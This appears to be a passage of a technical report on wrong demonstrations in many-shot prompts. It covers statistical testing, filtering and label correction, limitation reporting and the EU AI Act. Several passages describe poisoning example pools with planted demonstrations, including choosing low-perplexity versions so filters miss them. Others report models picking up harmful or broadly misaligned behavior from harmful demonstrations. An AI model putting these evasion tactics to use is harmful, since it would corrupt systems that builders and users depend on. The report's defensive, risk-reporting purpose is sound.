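Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a standard formula for how many questions it takes to detect a given gap 80% of the time. For a fall from 84% to 80%, the formula gives about 1,440 questions if the two sets of answers are unrelated. A paired test in which 8% of the answers change needs about 385.

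### Why one draw counts as one result

Every answer in a draw depends on the same demonstrations, so one unusually misleading example could change dozens of answers at once. A thousand questions therefore provide fewer than a thousand independent measurements of the harm from wrong examples. Miller describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one such test, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

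Suppose the ten draws at 25% noise lost 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 11 points, an average of 4. The interval around that average would be about 3.5 to 4.5 points if all 10,000 answers were treated as independent, but 2.0 to 6.0 if each draw were treated as one result. The average also doesn't show that the worst draw lost 11 of the 13 points that the clean examples had added.

Even the worst result from ten random draws may not be the worst possible, because there is a 35% chance that none of them is among the most harmful tenth of prompts. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 29 draws.

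Adding questions only narrows the interval around the result for the draws already tested, and those draws may be unusual. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar effect when a language model scores the answers. Standard errors that ignored variation from the choice of scoring model and its prompt were 53% to 70% too small, and in one dataset the resulting intervals became less reliable as the sample grew. A test with free-text answers may therefore need more than one scoring model as well as more than one draw.

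One way to allow for shared examples is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the result varies. It should resample whole draws and whole questions, as Liu and colleagues did in their comparison of demonstrations and documents. Another is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much the draws differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that the simple version assumes the same variance in every group, so the tester should check that assumption if results vary much more in some draws than in others.

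A sign-flip test is a simple way to check whether the errors had an effect. If they had none, each draw would be equally likely to show a gain or a loss, and the probability that all ten would change in the same direction would be 2/2¹⁰, or 0.002. With five draws, the p-value can't fall below 0.06, so at least six are necessary to reach the usual 5% threshold.

Repeated answers to the same question are not independent either, so Miller recommends averaging them before the analysis. He also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its answers, just to make the results steadier. Lowering it changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between questions.

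### Checking that the test works

A test can show harm where there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) guards against this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The tester can do the same for a many-shot prompt by running the clean version twice. If the two runs differ by 3 points, a 4-point loss in a single corrupted run is weak evidence of harm.

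The method that paper adapts also included positive controls, which are conditions with a known effect. A prompt with every label flipped could serve as one if the model is known to follow flipped labels. If the test detects no change, the scoring may be faulty. The method also set in advance how small a difference would count as negligible. A builder might decide before the test that a loss of up to 1 point is acceptable. The builder can then claim that the prompt meets this limit only if the whole interval for the loss lies below 1 point. An interval from −2 to 5 points includes zero but doesn't show that the errors are harmless, because the loss could be as large as 5 points.

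Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. Testing four kinds of corruption at five noise rates makes 20 comparisons, so a 5% threshold gives one false alarm on average if none of the errors has any effect. *evalci* can adjust for this with Holm's procedure, which tests the strongest result against the strictest threshold and loosens the threshold for each result after it.

### What goes wrong without a baseline

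In the worked example, accuracy falls from 84% to 68% at 50% noise, which is below the zero-shot score. A tester who hadn't measured the zero-shot score would see that the prompt kept about four-fifths of its accuracy, but not that removing every example would improve it. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* reports its noise results only relative to the clean prompt, so they show when performance drops but not when the examples stop being useful.

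Qiu and colleagues report both baselines, and their results on hard logic puzzles show how much the zero-shot score can change the conclusion. Their altered examples were still correct, so the table shows a break-even share of altered examples rather than a noise rate.

| Model | Zero-shot | Clean | All examples altered | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% | None; the examples always helped |
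| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% | About 88%, by interpolation |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.7% | None; even clean examples did not help |

Qwen3.5-9B lost only 1.8 points when every example was altered, the smallest loss of the three models. But comparing its results with its zero-shot score gives no evidence that it needs examples at all, so the small loss alone doesn't make it the best candidate for a prompt with doubtful examples. Qwen2.5-14B lost 6.9 points but still scored 11.1 points higher with the altered examples than with none.

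Leaving out the length control causes a different mistake. Suppose the builder in the worked example has a carefully checked 100-shot prompt that scores 86%. Expanding it to 500 examples with 25% noise lowers the score to 80%, and the builder blames the errors for all 6 points. But the clean 500-shot prompt scores 84%, so the errors account for 4 points and the change in length for 2. Correcting every answer would raise the score only to 84%, still 2 points below the 100-shot prompt.

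Deleting wrong examples has the same problem. If the builder removes the 125 wrong examples and accuracy rises, the shorter prompt may explain part of the gain. Removing 125 examples at random from another copy of the prompt would show how much.

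## Removing, correcting and limiting doubtful examples

If wrong examples lower accuracy too much in a test, a builder can repair the pool of examples, select from it more carefully, show fewer examples or change the model. Repairing the pool is the natural first step because it helps every prompt that uses the pool. Changing the model usually requires access to its weights, which most users of commercial models don't have.

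### What a filter removes

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 examples and 50 of them are wrong. A filter catches 80% of the wrong ones, but it also flags 10% of the correct ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Removed | 95 | 40 | 135 | 29.6% |
| Left in the pool | 855 | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |

The noise rate has fallen by more than three-quarters, but 70% of the examples that the filter removed were correct. Those 95 correct examples are unlikely to be a random sample of all the correct ones, because many filters flag whatever looks unusual, including rare cases. If the pool had 20 correct examples of a rare complaint and the filter flagged 10 of them, the prompt would lose half of its correct examples of that complaint. The loss would barely affect overall accuracy.

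The same filter does worse on a cleaner pool. With 10 wrong examples among 1,000, it would remove 8 wrong ones and 99 correct ones.

A safer policy is to have a person read the flagged examples before deleting any. In the first case, that person would check 135 of the 1,000 examples and correct the 40 wrong ones. The pool would keep all its examples, with 10 still wrong.

A single catch rate can also hide which errors remain. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong examples follow one false rule and the other 30 are scattered. A filter that catches all 30 scattered errors and 10 of the consistent ones catches 80% overall, but the 10 it misses all teach the same false rule. A builder can check for this by adding known errors of each kind to a verified sample and counting how many of each the filter flags.

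### Correcting the labels

Correcting a label saves an example that a filter would delete. Kang and colleagues trained a separate model to do this, using a small set of verified examples. In their tests this set was 10% of the training data, or roughly 370 to 900 examples. The method, which they call rectification, works as follows:

1. Retrieve groups of ten verified examples and replace 10% to 50% of their labels at random.
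2. Train a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to read all ten examples and write the ten original labels in order.
3. For each new question, retrieve ten examples from the noisy pool, correct their labels with this model and put the results in the prompt.

On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, GPT-Neo 2.7B scored 78.4% with clean labels. With half of the pool's labels wrong, it scored 51.5% without the corrector and 76.2% with it. This corrector read ten examples at a time. Correctors that read two or five at a time raised the score to only 72.1% and 70.1%.

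The corrector was less useful when few labels were wrong to begin with:

| Dataset | Correct labels after rectification, 10% noise | Correct labels after rectification, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC, paraphrases | 90.3% | 83.8% |
| SST-5, film reviews in five grades | 67.3% | 62.4% |
| Tweet, hate speech | 95.1% | 94.1% |

At 10% noise, 90% of the labels are already correct, so the corrector gained almost nothing on MRPC. On SST-5 it raised the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 33%, yet Llama-2-7B's average SST-5 score across all noise rates rose from 47.2% to 49.5%. Some of the corrector's mistakes may have been close to the right label, such as "good" for "great", which would probably do less harm than random labels.

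Kang and colleagues also tried simpler repairs based on a classifier trained on the verified examples. One dropped examples with labels to which the classifier gave a low probability, and another moved them to the start of the prompt, far from the question. On MRPC, accuracy fell rapidly with both methods as the noise rate rose, because the classifier itself made too many mistakes.

Rectification was designed for random label errors and tested on the same kind. It may not recognize a consistent error, particularly if the people who verified the training set share the misunderstanding that caused it. A builder with several hundred verified examples could more simply put those in a many-shot prompt and leave out the noisy pool. The study didn't test this, because its prompts held only ten examples. A corrector is more likely to be worth using when a system has to retrieve examples from a very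 large pool.

### Scoring synthetic examples

Deleting doubtful examples is less of a loss when a model wrote them, since it can write more. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Gemini wrote 3,000 examples for each task and rated each one 30 times on a five-point scale, with 30 real examples shown beside it. The researchers averaged each example's ratings, weighted by the probability Gemini gave to each rating, and kept the examples that scored above the median.

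They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Examples in the prompt | Translation | Reasoning | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples only | 0.553 | 0.650 | 0.539 |
| Real and unfiltered synthetic | 0.552 | 0.666 | 0.548 |
| Real and filtered synthetic | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.560 |
| Filtered synthetic only | 0.544 | 0.611 | 0.531 |

In translation, the synthetic examples helped only when they were filtered. The gain from filtering was 0.019, nearly four times the standard deviation of 0.005. In reasoning, the gain was larger, at 0.030, but it is less certain because it was about equal to the standard deviation.

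A filter that keeps the top half of 3,000 examples removes 1,500, however many are bad. If 150 were wrong, it would discard at least 1,350 good ones. If 2,100 were wrong, only 900 would be good, so at least 600 of those it kept would be wrong. A builder should read a sample from just above and just below the median before settling on it as the cutoff.

The filter's main weakness is that Gemini both wrote and scored the examples. If Gemini has learned something false, it may write the error into an example and then score that example highly. The 30 real examples show it what a typical example looks like, but they can't correct an error on a subject they don't mention.

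### Replacing suspects with their neighbors

A builder who can't repair the pool can still avoid its most doubtful entries when assembling a prompt. Gao and colleagues developed a method for this called local perplexity ranking. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*ₜ]

where *T* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to token *t* after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Wrong answers tend to raise it, because they seldom follow such questions in the text the model learned from.

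Perplexity alone is a poor filter, because difficulty raises it too. A hard math problem with the right answer can surprise a model more than an everyday question with a wrong one. Gao and colleagues therefore compare each example only with similar ones, which should be about equally difficult:

1. Choose candidates for the prompt in the usual way, at random or by similarity to the question.
2. Find the four examples in the pool most similar to each candidate.
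3. Calculate the perplexity of all five, reading each question and answer together, and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. Keep the candidate if it falls in the lower half of the list. Otherwise, replace it with the most similar neighbor that does.

Suppose a candidate has a perplexity of 14 and its neighbors have 9, 11, 12 and 16. The candidate's perplexity is the fourth-lowest of the five, so the method replaces the candidate with whichever of the neighbors at 9 and 11 resembles it more.

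The table shows Llama-2-7B's published scores, averaged over six text-generation datasets, with examples chosen by similarity to the question. As before, related errors are plausible wrong answers, and unrelated errors are answers from a different task.

| Answers in the pool | Without the method | With the method | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 42.6 | 42.2 | Not applicable |
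| 20% unrelated errors | 33.8 | 40.1 | 71% |
| 60% unrelated errors | 15.4 | 26.9 | 42% |
| 20% related errors | 39.5 | 40.7 | 40% |
| 60% related errors | 30.1 | 34.2 | 33% |

The largest gain was on the SciQ science questions, where the score with 60% unrelated errors rose from 29.3 to 48.1. With 60% related errors, it rose only from 49.5 to 56.3. Related errors are plausible and closer to what a real pool contains, so the smaller gains are the better guide to real use. The method also lowered scores by 1 to 2 points on some clean datasets, probably because it replaced good examples with less relevant ones.

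If ranks are counted from one, the method's published rule replaces any candidate that ranks third, fourth or fifth out of five, which would be about 60% of candidates in a clean pool. Replacing that many does little harm when a prompt needs eight examples from a pool of thousands, but a 500-shot prompt from a pool of 1,000 would soon fill with duplicates. Someone building such a prompt could replace only the candidate ranked last out of five. Gao and colleagues found that the method still helped with a more lenient threshold than their usual one. Each example's perplexity doesn't depend on the question, so the builder can calculate it once for the whole pool.

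The comparison with neighbors fails when most of the neighbors are wrong. With unrelated errors on four of the datasets, the gain shrank from 10.0 points at a noise rate of 60% to 0.9 at 90%. An entire pool is unlikely to be that noisy, but part of it may be. If six of eight delivery complaints carry the same wrong label, the two correct ones will have mostly wrong neighbors. The method also needs a reasonably capable scoring model. At 60% unrelated errors, it added 5.2 points for OPT-6.7B but only 0.5 for OPT-1.3B.

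One alternative is to ignore neighbors and pick the examples with the lowest perplexity from a larger set of candidates. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, this took about five times as long and usually did worse. It scored higher at 60% unrelated errors (30.2 against 27.9), which fits the idea that neighbors stop being useful once most are wrong.

Liang, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, tried to remove this weakness. Their method creates artificial neighbors for each example and uses them to correct its perplexity, giving a score for the example's own quality that shouldn't depend on how noisy the rest of the pool is. They report results comparable to those with a fully clean pool, even at extremely high noise rates. But the score is still based on perplexity, so an error to which the model assigns high probability could pass.

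Similarity is also a poor basis for choosing worked solutions. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, a study of prompts with many examples of step-by-step reasoning, found that retrieving similar examples helped on non-reasoning tasks but failed on reasoning tasks. Two problems can sound alike but need different methods, so replacing a suspect solution with one from the most similar problem could remove the only example of the method the model needs.

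### Showing fewer examples

Randomly cutting a prompt from 1,000 examples to 300 removes about 70% of the errors, but the expected share of wrong examples stays the same. If the harm depends on that share, the cut alone won't reduce it. The main advantage is that a person can check 300 examples more thoroughly than 1,000.

Stopping earlier may lose little accuracy. If performance levels off at 50 to 70 examples per category, as Upasani and colleagues found, a classifier with five categories needs only 250 to 350. Zhang, Lv and colleagues report in *More is not always better?* that performance eventually declines as examples are added, and they name noise from the added examples as one of two main causes.

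*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* offers one reason why extra examples stop helping. The researchers represented each example as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then measured the volume that the prompt's examples enclosed. In almost all the datasets, 64 examples already covered more than 80% of the volume of the full set. High coverage is little evidence that rare cases are included, though. If one category makes up 0.5% of a pool, a random sample of 300 examples has a 22% chance of containing none from that category. It is safer to set a minimum number of examples for each category and cut only from the common ones.

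When choosing which examples to keep, a builder can put verification ahead of similarity to the question. In the same study, elaborate selection methods rarely beat random choice in long prompts, so preferring verified examples should do little harm to performance. Placing the examples most similar to the question first or last also changed the study's average scores by no more than 0.009 on any type of task, so a builder can usually move doubtful examples without the new order itself lowering scores much. These results don't prove that the position of wrong examples is harmless.

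The equivalent step for an agent is to limit how much of its own history it sees. This works only if later tasks don't depend on the part left out.

### Tuning the context

Some methods leave the examples unchanged and adjust the model's internal representation of them. As a model reads a prompt, each layer stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, that its attention heads use later. In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026) start with the keys and values produced by the examples and adjust them through training, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

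The training uses the demonstrations as practice questions. For each one, the method hides that demonstration's stored numbers so that the model can't look up the answer. It then asks the model for the answer and adjusts the remaining numbers to make the given answer more likely. It also drops some of the stored numbers at random during training, so that the result doesn't depend too heavily on any one token.

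Lu and colleagues tested context tuning with errors by replacing the correct option with a wrong one in up to 75% of multiple-choice demonstrations. They compared it with ordinary prompting and with prefix tuning, which trains a similar set of numbers from a starting point unrelated to the demonstrations. Context tuning scored highest throughout, both on a collection of 26 language tasks and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

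The highest-scoring method may still have lost accuracy to the errors, because it also started ahead. With clean examples, it scored 44.2% on the language tasks, against 35.6% for ordinary prompting. The model, GPT-2, scored 34.9% on those tasks with no examples, so ordinary prompting had gained only 0.7 points that wrong answers could take away.

The training also treats wrong answers as targets. Scattered errors pull the stored numbers in different directions, which may be why the method still works despite them. Errors that all follow one rule would pull in the same direction, so context tuning could teach the false rule more thoroughly than prompting does. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, but they warn that the method may overfit on certain tasks.

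### Training the model to ignore distractions

A builder with more resources can retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues developed a training method called DrICL that gives examples different weights, partly to limit the effect of noisy ones. They report significant improvements in many-shot prompts, including on kinds of task not in the training data. Their benchmark goes up to 350 examples within 8,000 tokens, or about 23 tokens per example, so it can't show whether the method works for long documents or worked solutions.

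Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared several remedies for a related problem, in which a prompt contains text that doesn't help with the question. Their hardest distractors were passages that a language model had written to look relevant. These lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over 11 benchmarks from 77.8 to 48.0. The researchers then tried four remedies on three smaller models:

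- Prompting, with a format designed to help models find information in long contexts.
- Fine-tuning on example answers to questions with distractors.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct final answer.
- Reinforcement learning with an extra reward when the model picks out the useful information in the prompt before answering.

The table gives the average scores with the hardest distractors.

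| Model | No remedy | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Extra reward for finding the right source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Prompting barely helped the two Qwen models, and fine-tuning made both much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing abilities. If training rewards only the answer, a model can answer correctly from memory without learning to ignore the distractor. The extra reward gave all three models their best average, but it added only 2.8 points to the largest model's original score.

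The 8-billion-parameter model's recovery looks dramatic partly because the study uses the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and this model scored 0.8 on one test of tool use. The ordinary average of the same results still rises by a large amount, from 26.8 to 42.4. Even after the best training, the model's harmonic mean was 25.6, below the 32.4 it had scored without distractors.

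None of these distractors were wrong demonstrations. A model can learn to discard a passage that doesn't bear on the question, but a wrong demonstration has the same form and subject as the correct ones. The extra reward also depends on a reference that shows which information is useful, which a builder with doubtful examples doesn't have. The study's finding about similarity seems likely to carry over, though. The more a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they became, so a longer reasoning budget may not protect a system that retrieves examples similar to the question.

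Other methods change attention directly. Switching off the heads that copy wrong examples can also damage useful learning. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) instead adjusts how sharply the heads concentrate on a few tokens, and tests this partly on demonstrations with wrong labels. The paper treats those labels as a stand-in for any prompt unlike the model's training data, but a fluent wrong answer may not differ from that data in the same way.

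### Errors that pass the filters

Fluent errors are hard to detect with any method that relies on how improbable a text is under a model. Gao and colleagues found that plausible wrong answers had slightly lower perplexity than unrelated ones, and that even the gap between wrong and correct answers was small. An attacker can exploit this by scoring several versions of a planted example with a public model and submitting the one with the lowest perplexity.

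Planted examples with correct labels are even harder to deal with. A label corrector has nothing to correct in them, and a filter that looks for wrong answers should flag them no more often than other correct examples. If the 1,000-example pool contained ten of these, its filter would remove about one. Both methods have the same weakness with examples that were added in good faith and are correct but unhelpful, such as the edited film reviews that lowered accuracy in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. Marking the text as untrusted evidence doesn't readily work for demonstrations, because the model is supposed to imitate them.

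A filter that shares the model's mistakes can make a pool of examples look cleaner while leaving the worst errors in place. If the model has wrongly learned that card payments always clear in one day, it will assign high probability to examples that match this error and may flag the correct ones that contradict it. Removing the flagged examples would then raise the share of wrong examples on that subject. Using a different model as the filter helps less than expected, because when two models get the same question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer.

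Evidence from outside the models can reveal some of these errors. For translations, a native speaker could check the examples. For planted examples, the most useful evidence may be a record of who added each entry and when. If a contributor turns out to be malicious, the builder can use that record to remove everything they added, including the examples that look correct.

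## Reporting the risk as a limitation

No audit or filter finds every wrong example, so anyone who relies on a many-shot prompt needs to know how much risk is left. A limitation statement gives the conditions under which a result holds, so readers can judge whether their own are similar enough.

"Results may depend on the quality of the examples" is true of every many-shot prompt, so it doesn't help readers make a decision. A more informative statement, with figures from the invented classifier test, might be: "Accuracy was 84% with correct examples and 80% when a quarter of them followed a false rule. When about 44% followed the false rule, the prompt did no better than one without examples. The test did not include planted examples."

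Readers can use these figures to judge their own risk. A team with a 14% error rate of the same kind can expect to lose roughly 2 points and may accept that. A team with half its labels wrong would do better with no examples. A team that collects examples through a public form can see that the test did not cover the main risk the team faces.

### What to report

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
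| Number of examples, their source and how the system picks them | A retrieval system can gather errors that a random draw would spread out |
| Audited error rate, with its interval | It shows which of the tested noise rates are realistic |
| Kinds of error tested | Different errors cause different losses at the same noise rate |
| Accuracy at each noise rate, with the zero-shot and clean scores | Without both baselines, nobody can tell what the errors cost or whether the examples still help |
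| Break-even noise rate | Beyond it, the prompt works no better than having no examples |
| Positions of the wrong examples | The most harmful position differs between models |
| Who can add or edit examples | An audit for accidental errors says little about planted ones |
| Model version, settings and test dates | The same model name may later refer to a different version |
| Test questions and number of draws | Both affect the size of the measured loss and its uncertainty |
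| What the test left out | Readers may otherwise assume that the test covered it |

The name of a closed model doesn't identify a fixed version, so Liu and colleagues recorded the date of every run and kept the raw output in their study of harmful demonstrations. Saved output lets someone score the old answers again, as the researchers did with GPT-5.5, but it doesn't let anyone repeat the experiment if the provider has replaced the model.

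The choice of test questions can change a result just as much. The gaps of 30 to 32 points between demonstrations and documents came from Liu and colleagues' main set of questions. On a second set, chosen to bring out bad traits, the gaps were 53.3 to 58.1 points for finance and 51.4 to 67.6 for sports, depending on the prompt template. Quoting only the second set would make the effect look almost twice as large.

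### A model statement

The statement below uses the audit and test figures from the worked example. The remaining details are also invented.

> The system sorts customer messages into five categories, using a prompt with 500 examples drawn at random for each message from a pool of 10,000 support tickets. Two reviewers checked 300 random examples and found 9 wrong labels, an error rate of 3% (95% interval: 1.6% to 5.6%), so a prompt contains about 15 wrong examples on average (8 to 28). Six of the nine errors confused the same two categories. The team tested version 2.1 of the model at its default settings from 7 to 11 September 2026, with 1,000 questions. Accuracy was 71% with no examples, 84% with 500 verified examples, 80% when 25% of the examples followed a false rule, and 68% when 50% did. The last two scores are averages over ten random choices of which examples to corrupt. At 25% noise,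 the average loss was 4 points (95% interval: 2 to 6) and the largest was 11. In one draw, 55% of the wrong answers followed the false rule, compared with 25% for the clean prompt. The estimated break-even noise rate is 44% (38% to 50%, allowing only for uncertainty in the zero-shot score), and the loss at an error rate of 5.6%, estimated by interpolation, is about 0.9 points. Fourteen members of staff can add or edit examples, and the system logs each change. Customers cannot edit the pool, but the examples contain their messages. The false rule changed all five categories, and the team did not separately test the narrower confusion found in the audit. It also did not test scattered errors, errors confined to one topic, planted examples or other models. The wrong examples were in random positions, never in a block at the start or end of the prompt. All ten draws used the same 500 verified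 examples, so the team cannot tell from these results how much accuracy varies between sets of examples.

The last sentence describes a shortcut. Using ten separate random sets would have required the team to verify about 4,000 of the pool's 10,000 examples. A reader who knows about the shortcut can treat the interval of 2 to 6 points as too narrow for a system that draws new examples each time.

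The sentence about customers' messages also matters because customers can choose the wording of a future example even if they can't change its label. In earlier experiments, attackers did considerable damage by changing only the wording.

### Claims that the results do not support

Readers may apply a noise result to situations the test didn't cover. The most dangerous mistake is to assume that a model that tolerates random errors will also tolerate planted ones. In the GPT-4 tests by He and colleagues, altered examples with correct labels did more than twice as much damage as random labels. The team should therefore describe a test with random errors as evidence about accidental errors only.

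Results from short prompts can understate or overstate the risk in longer ones. Consistent errors may affect the model's answers only in a longer prompt, whereas broad misalignment in Gemini was less common with many harmful demonstrations than with a few. A team that tests a prompt with 16 examples and then deploys one with 500 has not measured the noise limit of the deployed prompt.

Classification results also do not carry over to free-text answers, so a summary or translation prompt needs its own test. Early classification tests showed small losses in performance even with half the labels wrong, but text generation got worse at a noise rate of 20%.

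A result for one model is weak evidence about another, even a newer one. The largest 2026 models resisted the edited film reviews that misled older ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recent, still picked up harmful behavior from demonstrations. A builder who switches models should repeat at least the zero-shot test, the clean test and one realistic noise rate.

An average loss also gives no upper limit on the loss from a particular prompt. The largest loss in a set of random draws supports a more careful claim. If *n* is the number of draws and *p* is a share of all such prompts, then

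confidence that at least a share *p* loses no more than the largest observed loss = 1 − *p*^*n*

With ten draws, the confidence reaches 95% when *p* is about 74%. The invented test therefore supports the claim that at least 74% of prompts with 25% noise lose no more than 11 points, but the rest could lose more. Raising the share to 95% at the same confidence takes 59 draws. Even then, the claim covers only errors placed at random, and an attacker would not place them that way.

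### Conference guidance and published papers

Research conferences already ask for much of this information. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for several language technology conferences, requires a section titled "Limitations". The section doesn't count toward the page limit, which is eight pages for a long paper and four for a short one, so authors have room to describe the risk specifically.

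The paper checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, includes a question on whether a paper's claims match how far its results can be expected to generalize. It also calls for important assumptions and limitations to appear in the abstract and introduction. An abstract for the invented classifier could do this in one sentence: "Accuracy fell by an average of 4 points when 25% of the examples followed a false rule, but we did not test planted examples."

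Authors may fear that reporting this risk will count against them. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations, not punish them. But neither the checklist item on claims nor the requirement for a limitations section mentions errors in demonstrations, so authors have to recognize the problem themselves.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* leaves a useful result about noise out of its limitations section. The introduction and conclusion both mention that noise does more harm on complex tasks, and the main text gives the 25% threshold. The limitations section covers only the cost of long prompts, the quality of synthetic examples and the lack of a theory to explain why selection methods matter so little. A reader who checks that section to decide whether to use a noisy pool would miss the most relevant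 finding.

The paper's ethics statement does warn people to choose examples carefully, because biased or harmful ones can spread or amplify problems in the model's output. The advice is sound but gives no error rate, task or type of error. The paper could have used its own results to write a better warning, such as "When we swapped answers at random, performance held up below about 25% noise but fell notably above it, especially for translation into Bemba and Ewe." The noise test was a small part of a paper about selecting examples, which may explain the omission.

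Liu and colleagues are much more specific. They state in the abstract that the effect depends on the model, and they name the models that showed no gap. They acknowledge that most of their positive results come from closed models, while the open models whose versions they could hold fixed mostly refused to follow the harmful examples. They also report that two of their experiments used only three sets of examples instead of ten.

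They are equally careful about the system message that eliminated broad misalignment in their tests. They present it as an addition to screening content, restricting what software tools can do and defending against planted instructions. A builder who read only the result could easily conclude that these other precautions were unnecessary.

Outside academic papers, a builder can put the statement in a model card, a short public description of a model and its uses. The builder can also put the audit result in a datasheet, a similar document for a dataset, where anyone who reuses the example pool can find it.

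### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require some of this reporting for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. A system that uses a many-shot prompt to screen job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that sorts support tickets probably would not.

Article 13 of the Act requires instructions for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The instructions must state the accuracy and robustness that testing has established and that the deployer can expect, as well as known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A rise in the share of wrong examples seems to be such a circumstance, especially if the provider, the organization that supplies the system, has measured its effect. The table of accuracy at different noise rates would then belong in the instructions.

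Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It sets no acceptable noise rate or accuracy loss, so a provider has to choose its own limit and be ready to justify it.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's timeline.

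### Between training data and input data

The Act has different rules for training data and input data, and demonstrations resemble both. Article 3 defines training data as data used for fitting an AI system's "learnable parameters". Input data is what a system receives and bases its output on. Demonstrations teach the model a task, as training data does, but they don't change its weights, so on a literal reading they are input data.

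The distinction matters because the rules on errors differ:

| Data | Example from the invented test | Required quality |
|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and testing data | The 1,000 test questions | Relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors |
| Input data that the deployer controls | The 500 demonstrations, if the deployer supplies them | Relevant and sufficiently representative |

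The first rule comes from Article 10 and the second from Article 26. If the literal reading is right, the Act regulates errors in the test questions more directly than errors in the demonstrations. The Act may also leave a gap when the provider writes the demonstrations and sells them as part of the system. Article 10 wouldn't cover them because they aren't training data, and this part of Article 26 applies only to deployers. Article 15 would still apply, because its duty of resilience concerns how the system performs, regardless of the data's legal category.

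Article 10 limits its requirements to testing data when developers don't use training techniques, but there is a case for reading it more broadly. A wrong demonstration can teach a false rule much as a wrong training example can, so it would be strange to check training examples but not demonstrations. The Commission's summary of the article also describes the requirements as covering all datasets used in high-risk systems, even without model training, though the summary isn't legally binding. A provider that wants to avoid the argument can audit its demonstrations to the stricter standard.

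How the builder uses the examples can also change their category. If a team fine-tunes a model on the same 500 examples, the examples become training data because fine-tuning changes the weights. Context tuning is harder to classify because it trains stored numbers instead of the weights. Those numbers look like learnable parameters, so the examples probably become training data too.

Article 15 lists attacks on the training dataset separately from inputs designed to make a model fail. It is unclear which category planted demonstrations belong to, because they reach the model as input but work much like poisoned training examples. Either way, the article's general duty to resist outsiders' attempts to alter a system's output should cover them.

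*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) traces unexpected changes in output to the model, its input data or its training data, and separates deliberate causes from accidental ones. Under this classification, accidental and planted errors in a prompt would both affect the input and differ only in intent, so a provider should report them separately. The paper also identifies shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions, and is intended to help those who write the technical standards.

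Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. An agent that saves its answers and rereads them carries this risk, but its weights stay fixed, so it is unclear whether it "continues to learn" in the legal sense. Its provider could report how it checks answers before storing them, how many wrong ones the check misses, and whether the error rate rises as the memory grows.
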